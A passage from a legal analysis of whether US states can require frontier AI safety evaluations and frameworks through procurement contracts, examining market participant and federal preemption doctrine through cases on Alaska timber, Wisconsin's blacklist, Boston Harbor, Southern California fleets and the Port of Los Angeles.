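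The state could reply that *Wunnicke* was about goods the state had already sold, whereas buyers often ask how a supplier runs its business. It could add that parts of a safety framework directly affect the product. If thieves steal a model from the developer's servers, they can study it for weaknesses and exploit those weaknesses against every customer, including the state. The plurality also objected to ignoring the relationship between a contract's subject and its conditions, which suggests that a close enough relationship could make a broad term permissible.

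That reasoning supports requirements for the model on offer, the computers that run it and the staff who respond when it fails. It gives much less support to requirements for a model that the developer trains and uses only internally. California's planned vendor certifications might avoid this problem if they only require a company to describe its safeguards, because a court may decide that their regulatory effect is not "substantial." San Francisco's equal benefits rule later tested how far a city's conditions can apply to its contractors' operations elsewhere.

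### Rules that exclude a company

An exclusion rule is harder to classify. It is formally a refusal to deal, the freedom that *Reeves* protects most clearly, and it imposes no duties under the contract. But shutting out any developer that has broken a safety law also puts pressure on how developers treat everyone, not just the state. Rehnquist's complaint in *Wunnicke* applies here too, because a state that may choose its partners freely can often get through selection what it may not demand in a contract.

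Under the Commerce Clause alone, an exclusion rule therefore has a somewhat better chance of surviving than a company-wide condition. Its chance improves if the misconduct bears on the purchase. A developer that hid a serious incident from a regulator may also hide one from a customer, and an ordinary buyer would take that into account. A rule aimed at foreign developers would be riskier, because Blackmun warned in *Reeves* that courts may scrutinize restraints on foreign commerce more closely. Federal preemption has a separate version of the exception, which the Court developed in cases on Wisconsin's blacklist and the Boston Harbor clean-up and which is less likely to protect rules that punish.

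### The ordinary test after the pork case

A state that does not qualify for the exception can still win the case. The court would treat the condition as regulation and ask whether it discriminates against companies from other states. Alaska's timber rule did, and courts strike down almost all laws that do. If the condition is even-handed, a challenger has to rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona requirement that growers pack Arizona cantaloupes within the state. Under *Pike*, an even-handed condition is valid unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

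*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California voted in 2018 to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small stalls, wherever the farm was. The state imports almost all its pork, so the cost fell mainly on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that earlier decisions had created an "almost per se" rule against state laws with effects outside the state. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that they "read too much into too little," according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Supreme Court Upholds California Limits on Pork Production* (2023).

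The producers, who did not allege purposeful discrimination, lost by five votes to four (SCOTUSblog, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, 2023). The majority was divided on how to apply *Pike*, and Gorsuch did not speak for the Court in the three subsections on that question (edited opinion in Barnett and Blackman, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, 2023). Most of the justices still accept that courts may weigh burdens against benefits, so a developer could bring a *Pike* claim, but it would have to show a heavy burden.

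The pork case especially helps Oregon. The leading American frontier developers are mostly Californian, so an Oregon safety condition would fall almost entirely on out-of-state companies. The same was true of California's pork law, and the Court did not treat that as discrimination. The pork law was also harsher than a purchasing term because it barred noncompliant pork from the whole California market, while a developer that rejects Oregon's terms can still sell to any private customer in the state.

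The comparison is weaker for a company-wide condition. California's law applied only to pork sold in the state, so a farmer could raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere. A developer can't divide its models this way if a framework must cover all of them, including models that may never have a user in the state. Under *Ross*, effects like these don't automatically make a state measure invalid, but the case doesn't decide how heavily they would count under *Pike*.

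### The argument from a national market

Opponents of state AI laws rely mainly on *Pike*. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) describes a *Pike* argument by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that laws such as New York's RAISE Act impose excessive costs on a national industry and are unlikely to make residents much safer. In *Artificial Authority*, Estrada (2025) also thinks state laws such as Colorado's AI Act invite scrutiny as potential burdens on interstate commerce, and favors a balanced national framework.

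Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, considers the argument "legally meritless" as applied to the main frontier safety laws. He points out that the Court in *Pike* expressly distinguished the cantaloupe rule from safety legislation, a field where it has long accepted local regulation. Whether the RAISE Act will make New Yorkers safer is a policy judgment, and under *Ross* most such judgments belong to voters and legislators. But he thinks a state would probably violate the Constitution if it burdened out-of-state developers and exempted its own.

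Bullock is more convincing on the law as it stands than on the possible effects of many states acting at once. One state's request for a test report costs a developer little, but complying with twenty states' different company-wide frameworks could cost a great deal, especially if the frameworks conflicted, and a court that still applies *Pike* might take that cost seriously. States can reduce the risk by accepting one another's evaluations. They should also avoid requiring local evaluators. A state may favor its own businesses while the exception protects it, but if the exception fails, that preference could make an otherwise even-handed safety term discriminatory.

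## Wisconsin's blacklist and the Boston Harbor clean-up

A state that satisfies the dormant Commerce Clause can still lose if its purchasing condition conflicts with a federal statute. Courts then ask whether the state was meeting its own needs as a buyer or using its contracts to enforce a policy. The Supreme Court developed this distinction in three labor law cases, and lower courts often apply a test that came from a dispute over tow trucks in Texas. The test matters only if the condition conflicts with a federal statute, and a frontier developer would currently struggle to find such a statute.

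### Wisconsin's three-year ban

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which the federal National Labor Relations Board enforces, protects the right of most private-sector workers to organize. From 1980, Wisconsin kept a list of companies that had broken the Act in three cases within five years, counting only cases in which a court had enforced the Board's order. For three years after a company was listed, state purchasing officials could not buy anything it made or sold.

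Wisconsin put Gould Inc., an Illinois company, on its blacklist in 1982. None of the divisions that had broken the law was in Wisconsin, and Gould no longer owned any of them. The state also refused to buy other companies' products if they contained Gould components.

In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban. Wisconsin argued that it was only deciding how to spend its own money, not regulating. Justice Blackmun called this "a distinction without a difference," at least for this ban. The state had conceded that it wanted to deter labor law violations, and he thought no other purpose could explain a ban that automatically shut out any company with three violations.

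The Court had long held that states may not regulate conduct that the Act protects or prohibits, or arguably does either. They also may not add their own penalties, because Congress chose the remedies and trusted the Board to apply them. Wisconsin's ban punished violations that the Board's remedies generally aim to correct. One of Gould's violations was a refusal to bargain. An employer that thinks the Board has wrongly approved a union election can get a court to review the decision only by refusing to bargain and waiting for the Board to act against it, so Wisconsin's rule treated even a company that did this in good faith as an offender.

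At least four other states had passed similar laws, and Blackmun also worried that each one would weaken the Board's control over enforcement a little more.

Wisconsin's last defense was the market participant exception. Blackmun replied that the state was not behaving like a private purchaser, and that in any case the exception reflects the concerns of the Commerce Clause, so it does not settle what states may do once Congress has legislated. A private company may boycott businesses that break labor law, but federal law often forbids governments from making choices open to private buyers. The freedom to choose trading partners, which supports an exclusion rule under *Reeves*, is therefore a much weaker defense when the challenge rests on a federal statute.

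### One labor agreement for one clean-up

Seven years later the Court allowed a public buyer to interfere far more with labor relations than Wisconsin had. A federal court had ordered the Massachusetts Water Resources Authority to clean up Boston Harbor, at an expected cost of $6.1 billion over ten years, and would not excuse delays caused by strikes. The authority's project manager negotiated an agreement in which the construction unions promised not to strike for ten years. In return, contractors had to find workers mainly through union hiring halls, and those workers had to join a union within seven days. The authority required every successful bidder and subcontractor to accept these terms.

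Nonunion contractors sued and won in the court of appeals, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993). The authority owned the treatment plants, paid for the work and wanted it finished on time. Congress had specifically allowed private builders to make agreements of this kind, and the justices saw no reason to treat a public owner differently. They would not infer a ban on a state managing its own property as a private owner lawfully could unless Congress had indicated one.

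The agreement governed only the harbor project. A contractor that accepted it could still run nonunion sites elsewhere, and a contractor with a poor labor record could still bid. So a state may impose very demanding terms if they serve the job it is paying for. An AI developer could not defeat a testing requirement merely by showing it was intrusive.

### California's limits on state money

In 2000 California passed AB 1889 to keep state money out of disputes over unions. The employers it covered included those that received state grants or more than $10,000 a year from state programs. They could not use that money to "assist, promote, or deter union organizing," but they could still campaign with their own funds.

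In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Brown* (2008), Justice Stevens wrote for seven justices that it was "beyond dispute" that California was regulating. The state had not tailored the limits to a particular job or adopted them to solve a purchasing problem. Congress had meant to leave employers free to argue about unions as long as they did not threaten or bribe workers, so the limits conflicted with federal policy even though employers had no competing federal rule to obey.

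California stressed that it had restricted only its own money, but Stevens concluded that the law's burdens would make it prohibitively expensive for employers to campaign on unionization at all. Employers had to keep records proving that they had spent no state money on union campaigns. If they mixed state funds with their own, the law presumed that the state's money had paid for part of any campaign spending. Violators owed the state three times the amount involved, and any taxpayer could sue.

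Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented. He thought refusing to pay for an activity was quite different from Wisconsin's attempt to make companies obey federal law, and pointed out that Congress had put the same restriction in three of its own funding programs. His distinction is sound in principle, but the record-keeping rules and penalties made it hard to rely on in this case.

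The decision is a warning about how states enforce safety conditions. Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that companies that misdescribe their safeguards in the planned vendor certifications could face fraud claims or actions under the California False Claims Act. That statute allows triple damages and some private lawsuits. It resembles AB 1889 only to a limited extent, because it applies to state contracts generally and a company can avoid liability by telling the truth. A term that barred developers from spending state money on dangerous training runs would be much closer to AB 1889. Developers do not normally separate one customer's payments from another's, so they would find it very hard to prove that they had complied.

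### Two questions about a towing contract

Police in Bedford, Texas, used to call local towing companies in turn to remove abandoned and wrecked cars. In 1995 the city decided to use a single contractor. Bidders had to guarantee that they would arrive within 15 minutes and have access to a truck that could move a tractor-trailer. Cardinal Towing, a losing bidder, argued that the contract violated a federal statute that stops states and cities from regulating trucking companies' prices, routes and services.

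Judge Garwood (1999), in *Cardinal Towing & Auto Repair, Inc. v. City of Bedford, Texas*, rejected the claim for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. He drew two questions from the Boston Harbor decision:

1. Does the measure essentially reflect the government's own interest in buying what it needs efficiently, judged by how private parties typically behave in similar circumstances?
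2. Is the measure narrow enough to defeat an inference that its main goal was to encourage a general policy, rather than to solve a specific problem for the buyer?

Bedford passed both parts of the test. A city that wants its roads cleared obviously needs a fast response and heavy trucks, and a private customer might well ask for the insurance and record-keeping that Bedford also required. The terms did not cover how quickly Cardinal reached its other customers, and Bedford did not apply them to unrelated contracts.

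The city did not pay for the tows, because the bill went to the car's owner. Garwood still treated the city as a consumer because it chose the company and needed the work done. A state could make the same argument if a developer gave its AI tools to state employees for free.

For contrast, Garwood cited a presidential order that the D.C. Circuit had struck down in 1996. The order barred federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, so any company that hoped for federal work would have had to stop the practice even on projects with no federal involvement. A company-wide safety condition similarly reaches work outside the state's contract.

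### Whether one answer is enough

Since Bedford passed both parts of the test, Garwood did not have to decide whether passing one would have been enough. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Oregon, has since held that one is enough. Under Paez (2010), in *Johnson v. Rancho Santiago Community College District*, a government can show either that it is buying as a private party would or that its measure is too narrow to count as regulation.

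The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, was stricter in a 2004 case about a Pittsburgh hotel, *Hotel Employees v. Sage Hospitality*. The court held that a condition must serve the government's financial interest in a project and be tailored to that interest. A safety condition that survives in Oregon could therefore fail in Pennsylvania.

The *Johnson* case also shows how broad a buyer's policy can be. A community college district in Southern California had $337 million in voter-approved bonds to spend on its buildings. It imposed a union labor agreement on every bond-funded project worth more than $200,000 that began within a three-year period (27 projects, by its own count), and the agreement survived a legal challenge. The Justice Department's *Building and Construction v. Allbaugh* brief concerns a still broader policy, a presidential order on labor agreements for federal and federally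 funded construction, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2002. These decisions suggest that a state can use a standard safety clause across many AI contracts if the clause meets a similar need in each.

Courts seem to give a buyer's motives less weight than the terms it adopts. The unions had supported the college district's bond measure before they asked for the agreement. The district had made no formal study of costs and benefits, and its board had heard estimates that the agreement could raise costs by as much as 30%. These facts were strong evidence of a political bargain, but the district still won. California, by contrast, lost in court over AB 1889. The law's preamble declared that the state would stay neutral about unions, but its terms exempted some spending that helped them.

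An admission can still hurt a state's case. Wisconsin's concession confirmed what its rigid ban already suggested. But a court applying the first question compares the state with private buyers, so it could uphold a requirement that many of them also impose, even with the preamble to N-5-26.

### The missing federal statute

A developer that relies on *Gould* must first identify a federal statute that the state's condition would undermine. Without one, the developer has no preemption claim, and the state does not need to prove that it was acting as an ordinary buyer.

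*Gould* also involved a statute that displaces much more state law than most federal statutes do. Congress put a single agency in charge of national labor policy, and the Court bars states from regulating anything the Act even arguably covers. The doctrine under which California lost also bars them from regulating some conduct that the Act leaves unregulated. Garwood noted that courts look for a "clear and manifest" intention before finding that Congress has taken away a traditional state power, and that setting the terms of public contracts is one of those powers.

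By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comparable general statute for frontier AI, one that set safety duties for developers or gave an agency sole authority to enforce them. Pillsbury reports that the White House published a framework in March in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." Neither a request to Congress nor a pending bill displaces state law.

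A developer could look for help in older statutes, but they fit poorly:

- *Export controls* restrict the transfer of some technology abroad. They could conflict with a contract that made a developer give foreign evaluators access to a restricted model, but not with most testing requirements.
- *Section 230* of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. A purchasing term about a model's own answers does not impose that kind of liability.
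- *The Federal Trade Commission Act* prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, but states have long enforced similar laws alongside it.

The National Labor Relations Act is the statute most likely to preempt a state's conditions, but only those about a developer's workforce. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and a state might want similar protection in its contracts. The federal Act already protects workers who act together over their working conditions, which could include a joint protest about safety in their own lab. If a state excluded developers because the Board had found that they punished such workers, it would repeat Wisconsin's mistake. A clause protecting an individual who reports a dangerous model to a regulator is probably safer, because it is mainly about public safety and Blackmun left room for state policies that affect labor law only peripherally.

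Bloomberg Government's commentary on California's order warned that there might soon be "50 states with 50 procurement standards." Blackmun objected to multiplying state laws because they undermined a federal enforcement system. No federal AI statute establishes such a system, so conflicting state terms do not create a preemption claim, though the burden they impose may matter under *Pike*.

Congress could change this quickly. If it put a federal agency in charge of AI safety and set a fixed list of penalties, state rules that excluded companies for breaking the federal law would be at risk under *Gould*. If it decided instead that developers should be free to choose their own tests, state contracts that required particular tests would be at risk under *Brown*. States therefore have good reason to draft conditions that would pass the *Cardinal Towing* test, even though they may not need to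 yet.

### Safety conditions under the test

Conditions on the delivered product are the easiest to defend, though some are easier than others. Private companies often ask software suppliers for an outside security report before trusting them with sensitive data. A state that requires independent tests for data leaks, or for an AI agent's resistance to hijacking, is doing much the same. Tests for whether a model helps with biological weapons are harder to justify as a buyer's concern. Staff at a tax office are unlikely to ask how to make a pathogen, and the state's interest in preventing an attack comes mostly from its role as a government. The Ninth Circuit's rule could help, because a requirement to test only the purchased model might be upheld on its narrow scope alone. The requirement would be safer still if the state could point to a use where the danger is real, such as work in public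 health laboratories.

Oregon's third-party review would probably pass if it covers only the models that state agencies use. *Johnson* suggests that applying one policy to every agency need not count against it. Oregon's case would be weaker if it required the same costly review for a writing assistant as for an agent that handles medical records. Garwood cited another court's comment that private parties do not ordinarily adopt policies that raise their costs regardless of the circumstances. Oregon could address this concern by matching the depth of each review to the risks of the planned use.

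If Oregon instead reviewed the developer's practices as a whole, the result would be much the same as under *Wunnicke*. The state could defend questions about the security of the model it uses. Questions about internal models, or a kill switch for every customer, would probably fail both parts of the test. They would therefore be among the first terms preempted if Congress passed a conflicting statute.

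Exclusion rules are the most vulnerable to legal challenge, and California's proposed ineligibility rule has much in common with Wisconsin's. It would apply after a court ruling, and its text does not require the misconduct to be related to the purchase. California's best answer is that privacy is often relevant to the purchase. A company that has unlawfully collected personal data is a worrying choice to handle residents' records, and a careful private buyer might avoid it too.

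The risk of preemption would also depend on which law the company had broken. If it had violated California's own privacy law, exclusion would add a consequence to state rules and interfere much less with federal enforcement. Rulings under federal law need more care because the statutes differ. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work, leaves states considerable room for their own measures, while the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids them to impose liability inconsistent with its terms. A ruling that a company had punished its workers for organizing would be the riskiest basis for exclusion, because the facts would be almost the same as in *Gould*, even if California described the violation as one of civil liberties.

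The Government Operations Agency could avoid much of this trouble by leaving labor cases out of the rule. It could also let officials consider whether the misconduct matters to the contract and whether the company has since corrected it. Wisconsin allowed almost no such discretion, so it banned Gould over divisions the company no longer owned. However, Pillsbury expects that losing bidders could protest an award to a company that the state should have excluded, and officials who fear those protests may start applying the rule automatically instead of using their discretion.

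## Clean fleets in Southern California and trucks at the Port of Los Angeles

If Congress bars states from setting safety standards for frontier AI, developers will argue that the ban also stops states from demanding safeguards as customers. Courts have considered similar arguments in two disputes over vehicles in Southern California, under federal statutes with different wording.

### Six rules for cleaner fleets

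The South Coast Air Quality Management District controls air pollution in and around Los Angeles, the only area the federal government classed as having "extreme" ozone pollution. In 2000 the district adopted six rules on what operators of fleets of 15 or more vehicles could buy or lease. The rules covered street sweepers, cars and lighter trucks, buses, garbage trucks, airport shuttles and taxis, and heavy trucks. Some required vehicles that ran on natural gas, electricity or another alternative to diesel, while others also accepted vehicles that met California's low-emission standards. All six applied to government fleets, and three also applied to private ones. Operators that broke the rules could face fines.

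Engine manufacturers sued under section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act, which bars states and local governments from adopting or trying to enforce "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles. California can get a federal waiver for its own standards, but had none for the fleet rules. The district replied that it had set no standard because it had only told buyers to choose among vehicles already approved for sale in California, and two lower courts agreed.

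In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 8–1 to reject the defense that the district had regulated only buyers. Justice Antonin Scalia defined a standard as a criterion that a vehicle must meet, such as a limit on its emissions or a device it must carry. The criterion is the same whether a government enforces it against the manufacturer or the buyer. He added that a manufacturer's right to sell an approved vehicle means little if customers may not buy it, and that if one district could adopt such rules, every other district could too. If Congress barred state "standards" for frontier models, a state could not avoid the ban by arguing that it had regulated only buyers.

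Justice David Souter, dissenting, argued that the rules never forced anyone to build a cleaner engine, because they exempted a fleet if no suitable vehicle was on the market. Congress had acted because carmakers feared having to meet a different specification in each state, and in his view a rule about choosing among existing models did not create that problem. Scalia thought that once one manufacturer offered a compliant vehicle, the rules would push the others to match it, and that it was fanciful to call this pressure ordinary competition. A similar exemption in an AI rule, for cases where no developer offers an evaluated model, would therefore not save the rule from preemption.

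The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether any of the six rules was invalid, partly because some might count as "internal state purchase decisions" that deserve different treatment. Souter doubted that the majority could consistently exempt such rules, since a purchasing guideline that specifies emissions seems to "adopt" a standard even if it applies only to the government's own purchases. His point is hard to answer from the text alone, so a state's defense has to rest on an assumption about what Congress did not intend to preempt.

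### The government's own vehicles

On remand, the trial judge held that the rules were valid for state and local governments. Judge Fletcher (2007), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Maintenance District*, agreed. He relied on the presumption from the Boston Harbor case that Congress does not restrict how a state manages its own property unless Congress indicates otherwise. He found that Section 209(a) stops states from imposing emission standards, but not from spending their own money on vehicles cleaner than federal law requires.

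The manufacturers raised several objections that an AI developer would probably repeat. They argued that the rules were meant to reduce air pollution and so had nothing to do with efficient purchasing. Fletcher replied that "efficient" does not merely mean "cheap." A purchase is efficient if it serves the buyer's purposes, and FedEx and UPS had chosen to add cleaner vehicles to their fleets for their own purposes. This reading helps a state that wants to test a model for dangers to the public as well as to its own offices. It would help more if the state could show, as the district did, that large private buyers share its concern.

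The manufacturers also objected that the district was directing cities and other local bodies to spend money that did not belong to the state. Fletcher saw no reason this should matter if state law allowed it. But he noted that in 1984 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, had refused to apply the exception to a state measure that covered local governments' contracts as well as the state's own. A state in that circuit would face less legal risk if it set AI terms only for its own agencies and let cities choose whether to adopt them.

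The manufacturers also complained that government purchases made up a large share of the market, so special terms for them would undermine a uniform national standard. They had no evidence of the size of that share and cited no case in which a state had lost the exception because of its buying power. Fletcher added that Congress could amend the Act if state purchasing became a problem.

Fletcher's decision is the best precedent a state buyer has against an express ban, but it rests partly on concessions that an AI developer would not have to make. The manufacturers accepted that the market participant exception applied to section 209(a). Their lawyer and the federal government's lawyer had also told the Supreme Court that rules limited to state and local purchases were valid. Fletcher warned that the exception may have a different scope under other federal statutes.

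Fletcher sent the rules for private and federal fleets back to the trial court. The hardest cases involved private companies doing public work, such as sweeping streets for a city. According to NRDC's *Court Ruling Upholds Clean Vehicle Fleet Rules*, the district and its allies believed the exception covered these companies too, but the trial judge had not ruled on the point. Fletcher upheld the rule requiring agencies to hire sweeping services with cleaner vehicles where they could. A state worried about the AI tools its consultants use can likewise tell agencies what to require in consulting contracts instead of regulating the consultants directly.

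California later had the same split between public and private fleets. Its 2023 Advanced Clean Fleets rule required many operators to switch gradually to zero-emission trucks. According to Alston & Bird (2026), it originally covered port trucks, state and local government fleets, and "high priority" fleets, including those with 50 or more trucks. In January 2025 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) withdrew its request for a federal waiver and stopped enforcing the parts that needed one. The part covering state and local government fleets needed no waiver and stayed in force, according to Morrison Foerster's *Advanced Clean Fleets Regulations No Longer in Force* (2025).

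CARB later voted to repeal the requirements for private and federal fleets. Under further changes, a public agency must count the vehicles that work for it under contract, but private fleets have no duties of their own. An AI rule addressed to state agencies could similarly survive a federal law that ended the state's rules for developers.

### Contracts at the port

The Port of Los Angeles belongs to the city, which leases its terminals to companies that load and unload ships. Short-haul trucking companies carry the cargo in and out. They used to deal only with the terminal operators and had no contract with the port. Neighborhood and environmental groups had held up the port's expansion for almost ten years over traffic, pollution and safety. To win these groups' support, the port began a program in 2007 that required every trucking company to sign a "concession agreement" before its trucks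 could enter.

A company that signed had to put a placard with a phone number for complaints on each truck and submit a plan showing where each truck would park off the street. Other terms covered its finances, truck maintenance and employment of drivers. The port could suspend or expel a company for a major breach. It also amended its tariff, a kind of city ordinance, so that a terminal operator committed a crime each day it let in an unregistered truck. The penalty was a fine of up to $500 or up to six months in prison.

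A trucking association sued under the same federal statute that the losing bidder for Bedford's towing contract had used. The statute preempts state and local measures on trucking companies' prices, routes or services only if they have "the force and effect of law." The Ninth Circuit upheld the placard and parking terms because they served the port's business interest in better relations with its neighbors.

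In *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the statute does not affect ordinary contracts, such as a port's agreement to pay a company a set price to move goods. She was also willing to assume that the port had acted for commercial reasons. But the port had used "the hammer of the criminal law" to make truckers accept its terms, which no private business can do. Only terminal operators faced prosecution, but this made no difference because they could avoid it only by turning away truckers that refused the terms.

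Seifter's *In deciding American Trucking, the Court takes a narrow road* (2013) stressed how little the Court had decided. Kagan did not say whether the terms would have had the force of law if the port had enforced them only by expulsion. Since the port owned the terminals, it could perhaps have put the same demand in its leases and used a landlord's ordinary remedies. She also left open whether a preemption clause without the words "force and effect of law" exempts a government's commercial dealings. The Clean Air Act clause lacks those words, so the Supreme Court could still reject Fletcher's reading of it.

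The manufacturers had pointed to the criminal sanctions and fines in the fleet rules, and Fletcher answered that a purchasing decision does not change its character with the means of enforcing it. That argument is weaker after Kagan's opinion, under which the means of enforcement can decide the case. Fletcher's result is still defensible, because any penalties for breaking the public fleet rules would have fallen on governments that the state already controls, whereas the port threatened private companies.

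### An agreement with no purchase behind it

A state can't avoid preemption just by putting a standard into a contract. In 2023 CARB signed the Clean Truck Partnership with truck manufacturers including Daimler and Volvo. CARB promised several rule changes the industry wanted. In return, the manufacturers promised to meet California's standards in the state even if they or others defeated the federal waivers in court. CARB bought no trucks under the agreement, which contained no penalties.

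Congress and President Trump moved to cancel three of California's waivers in June 2025, and four manufacturers then sued to escape the agreement. CARB sued them for breach of contract on October 27. Four days later, in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily barred the state from enforcing the agreement. The court treated CARB's contract suit as an attempt to enforce preempted standards, at least in part, because the manufacturers had promised, among other things, to sell only zero-emission trucks from model year 2036, a requirement for which California had never obtained a waiver. The Justice Department, which had joined the case against California, dismissed the agreement's label as irrelevant ("Agreement, contract, partnership, mandate — whatever California wants to call it").

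The ruling is preliminary. The court found "serious questions" about whether the agreement was preempted, and Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board* (2025) lists requests for a final judgment between April and June 2026 but no decision on them. The case still suggests a limit to the contract defense, because CARB offered regulatory relief in exchange for conduct across the whole California market. A state that pays for an AI model and asks for a test of that model is in a much better position than one that offers a developer lighter regulation for the same test.

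### One evaluation clause, written twice

Suppose a state wants an independent misuse evaluation of every frontier model its agencies use. It could write the requirement as a contract term:

> The supplier will not give the agency access to a model until an independent evaluator has tested that model for misuse and the agency has accepted the report. If the supplier breaches this term, the agency may withhold payment or end the contract.

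Or it could adopt a rule backed by fines:

> No company may supply a model to a state agency until an independent evaluator has tested that model for misuse and the agency has accepted the report. A company that violates this rule is liable for a civil penalty of up to $50,000 a day.

The contract term and the rule require the same test of the same models. If Congress preempted state AI safety provisions that have the "force and effect of law," the contract term should survive, because a developer accepts it voluntarily and risks losing only the sale. The rule would probably be preempted because it carries a civil fine. A fine is milder than the port's criminal penalties, but a private customer can't impose either.

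The outcome would be less certain if Congress banned any state "standard" for AI models, since the contract term and the rule with fines both set a standard as Scalia defined it. The contract term would depend on Fletcher's presumption that Congress leaves a state's own purchases alone, which a court in California or Oregon would probably apply unless the new statute indicated otherwise. The state could argue that the rule with fines also concerns only its own purchases. Fletcher's remarks about enforcement would support that argument, but they don't fit well with Kagan's opinion when the state fines private suppliers.

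If Congress expressly preempted procurement conditions, both versions would probably fail, because clear statutory language overrides the presumption. Fletcher left open whether the Constitution protects some state purchasing from Congress, but relying on that would be risky for a state. States therefore have as much reason to monitor the wording of federal AI bills as to draft their own contracts carefully.

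The contract term needs careful drafting even under a favorable statute. A daily charge for a late report is an ordinary commercial remedy if it roughly matches what the delay costs the state, but a charge high enough to punish the supplier would look like a fine. The California False Claims Act should not make the term a government penalty, because a supplier that admits it has no evaluation loses only the sale.

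The contract version also works when the state buys through a reseller, which would promise to supply only evaluated models. Fining resellers for supplying unevaluated models instead would repeat the port's mistake with the terminal operators, which was to use a penalty on one company to control another.

A governor or legislature can still order agencies to put the term in their contracts. Such an order legally binds only the agencies, as the fleet rules for public vehicles do. Oregon's order could work this way if the final criteria govern what agencies buy and leave enforcement to the contracts.

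A milder option is to give extra points to bidders that have an evaluation. Scalia did not decide whether section 209(a) applies to voluntary incentives, though he thought it at least arguable that the ban covers only enforceable standards.

### Terms that reach beyond the purchase

Putting a safety condition in a contract gives a state less protection if the condition covers models the state is not buying. A duty to evaluate every frontier model the supplier trains would resemble the fleet rules for private operators, which Fletcher did not protect. It would probably fail under a ban on "standards." The state would have a better argument under a "force and effect of law" clause, because Kagan looked at the means of enforcement and the developer would still risk only losing the sale. But she was describing a government that contracts "just as a private party would," and private customers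 probably seldom ask for evaluations of models they are not buying.

Newsom has already planned something similar for trucks. On the day President Trump signed the resolutions against the waivers, the governor ordered CARB to list the manufacturers that kept following its requirements and to favor them in decisions on procurement, funding and incentives. This would reward a manufacturer for how it builds trucks for all its California customers, not just the trucks it builds for the state. The manufacturers challenged the order in the Daimler case, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found the harm too speculative because agencies had not yet acted on the order. An early challenge to California's AI vendor certifications would probably fail for the same reason.

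The port case also bears on exclusion rules. In 1954 the U.S. Supreme Court had held that Illinois could not bar a federally licensed trucking company from its highways for past safety violations, because Congress had given a federal agency the power to suspend licenses. The truckers argued that the port could not expel them for past breaches either. Kagan left that question open because the port had never expelled anyone for past breaches, but she noted that the 1954 decision does not stop a state from taking a truck off the road while it is breaking the rules.

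If Congress licensed frontier developers, a state that excluded a developer for a violation the developer had since corrected would invite the same argument. The developer's case would be weaker than the trucking company's because the developer could still sell to everyone else, but so could Gould when Wisconsin blacklisted it. A state would be safer refusing a model only until the developer produced the missing evaluation than banning the company for three years.

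## Federal policy on state AI rules and its exception for procurement

The Trump administration has tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but its two main policy documents would exempt state purchasing. Neither document is law, and the proposals before Congress are worded differently, so a state cannot assume that a federal law would keep the exception.

### The moratorium of 2025

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI rules to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. The ban would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes narrow exceptions, including ones for measures that promote innovation and for generally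 applicable laws. The ban's text mentioned procurement only as one of several procedures that states could streamline to speed up AI adoption. A developer could have argued that Congress therefore meant to preempt purchasing rules that slow adoption, such as a requirement for an independent test.

The Senate Commerce Committee proposed withholding federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI. On July 1, 2025, the full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republican leaders tried again in November with the annual defense bill, and President Trump endorsed the idea on social media, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) noted that the proposed text was still secret several days into that attempt. The attempt also failed.

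Research by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, helps explain these defeats. It found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without a federal replacement, and that major preemption laws have typically had support from both parties. The moratorium offered states and safety advocates nothing in exchange for the rules they would lose.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump turned to his own officials next. His order of December 11, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and tells agencies to act against state laws until Congress adopts one:

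- The Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and deny the states concerned part of their federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
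- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs."

The order cannot itself displace a state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, but a president's instructions to federal agencies do not. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts follow an international court's ruling, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

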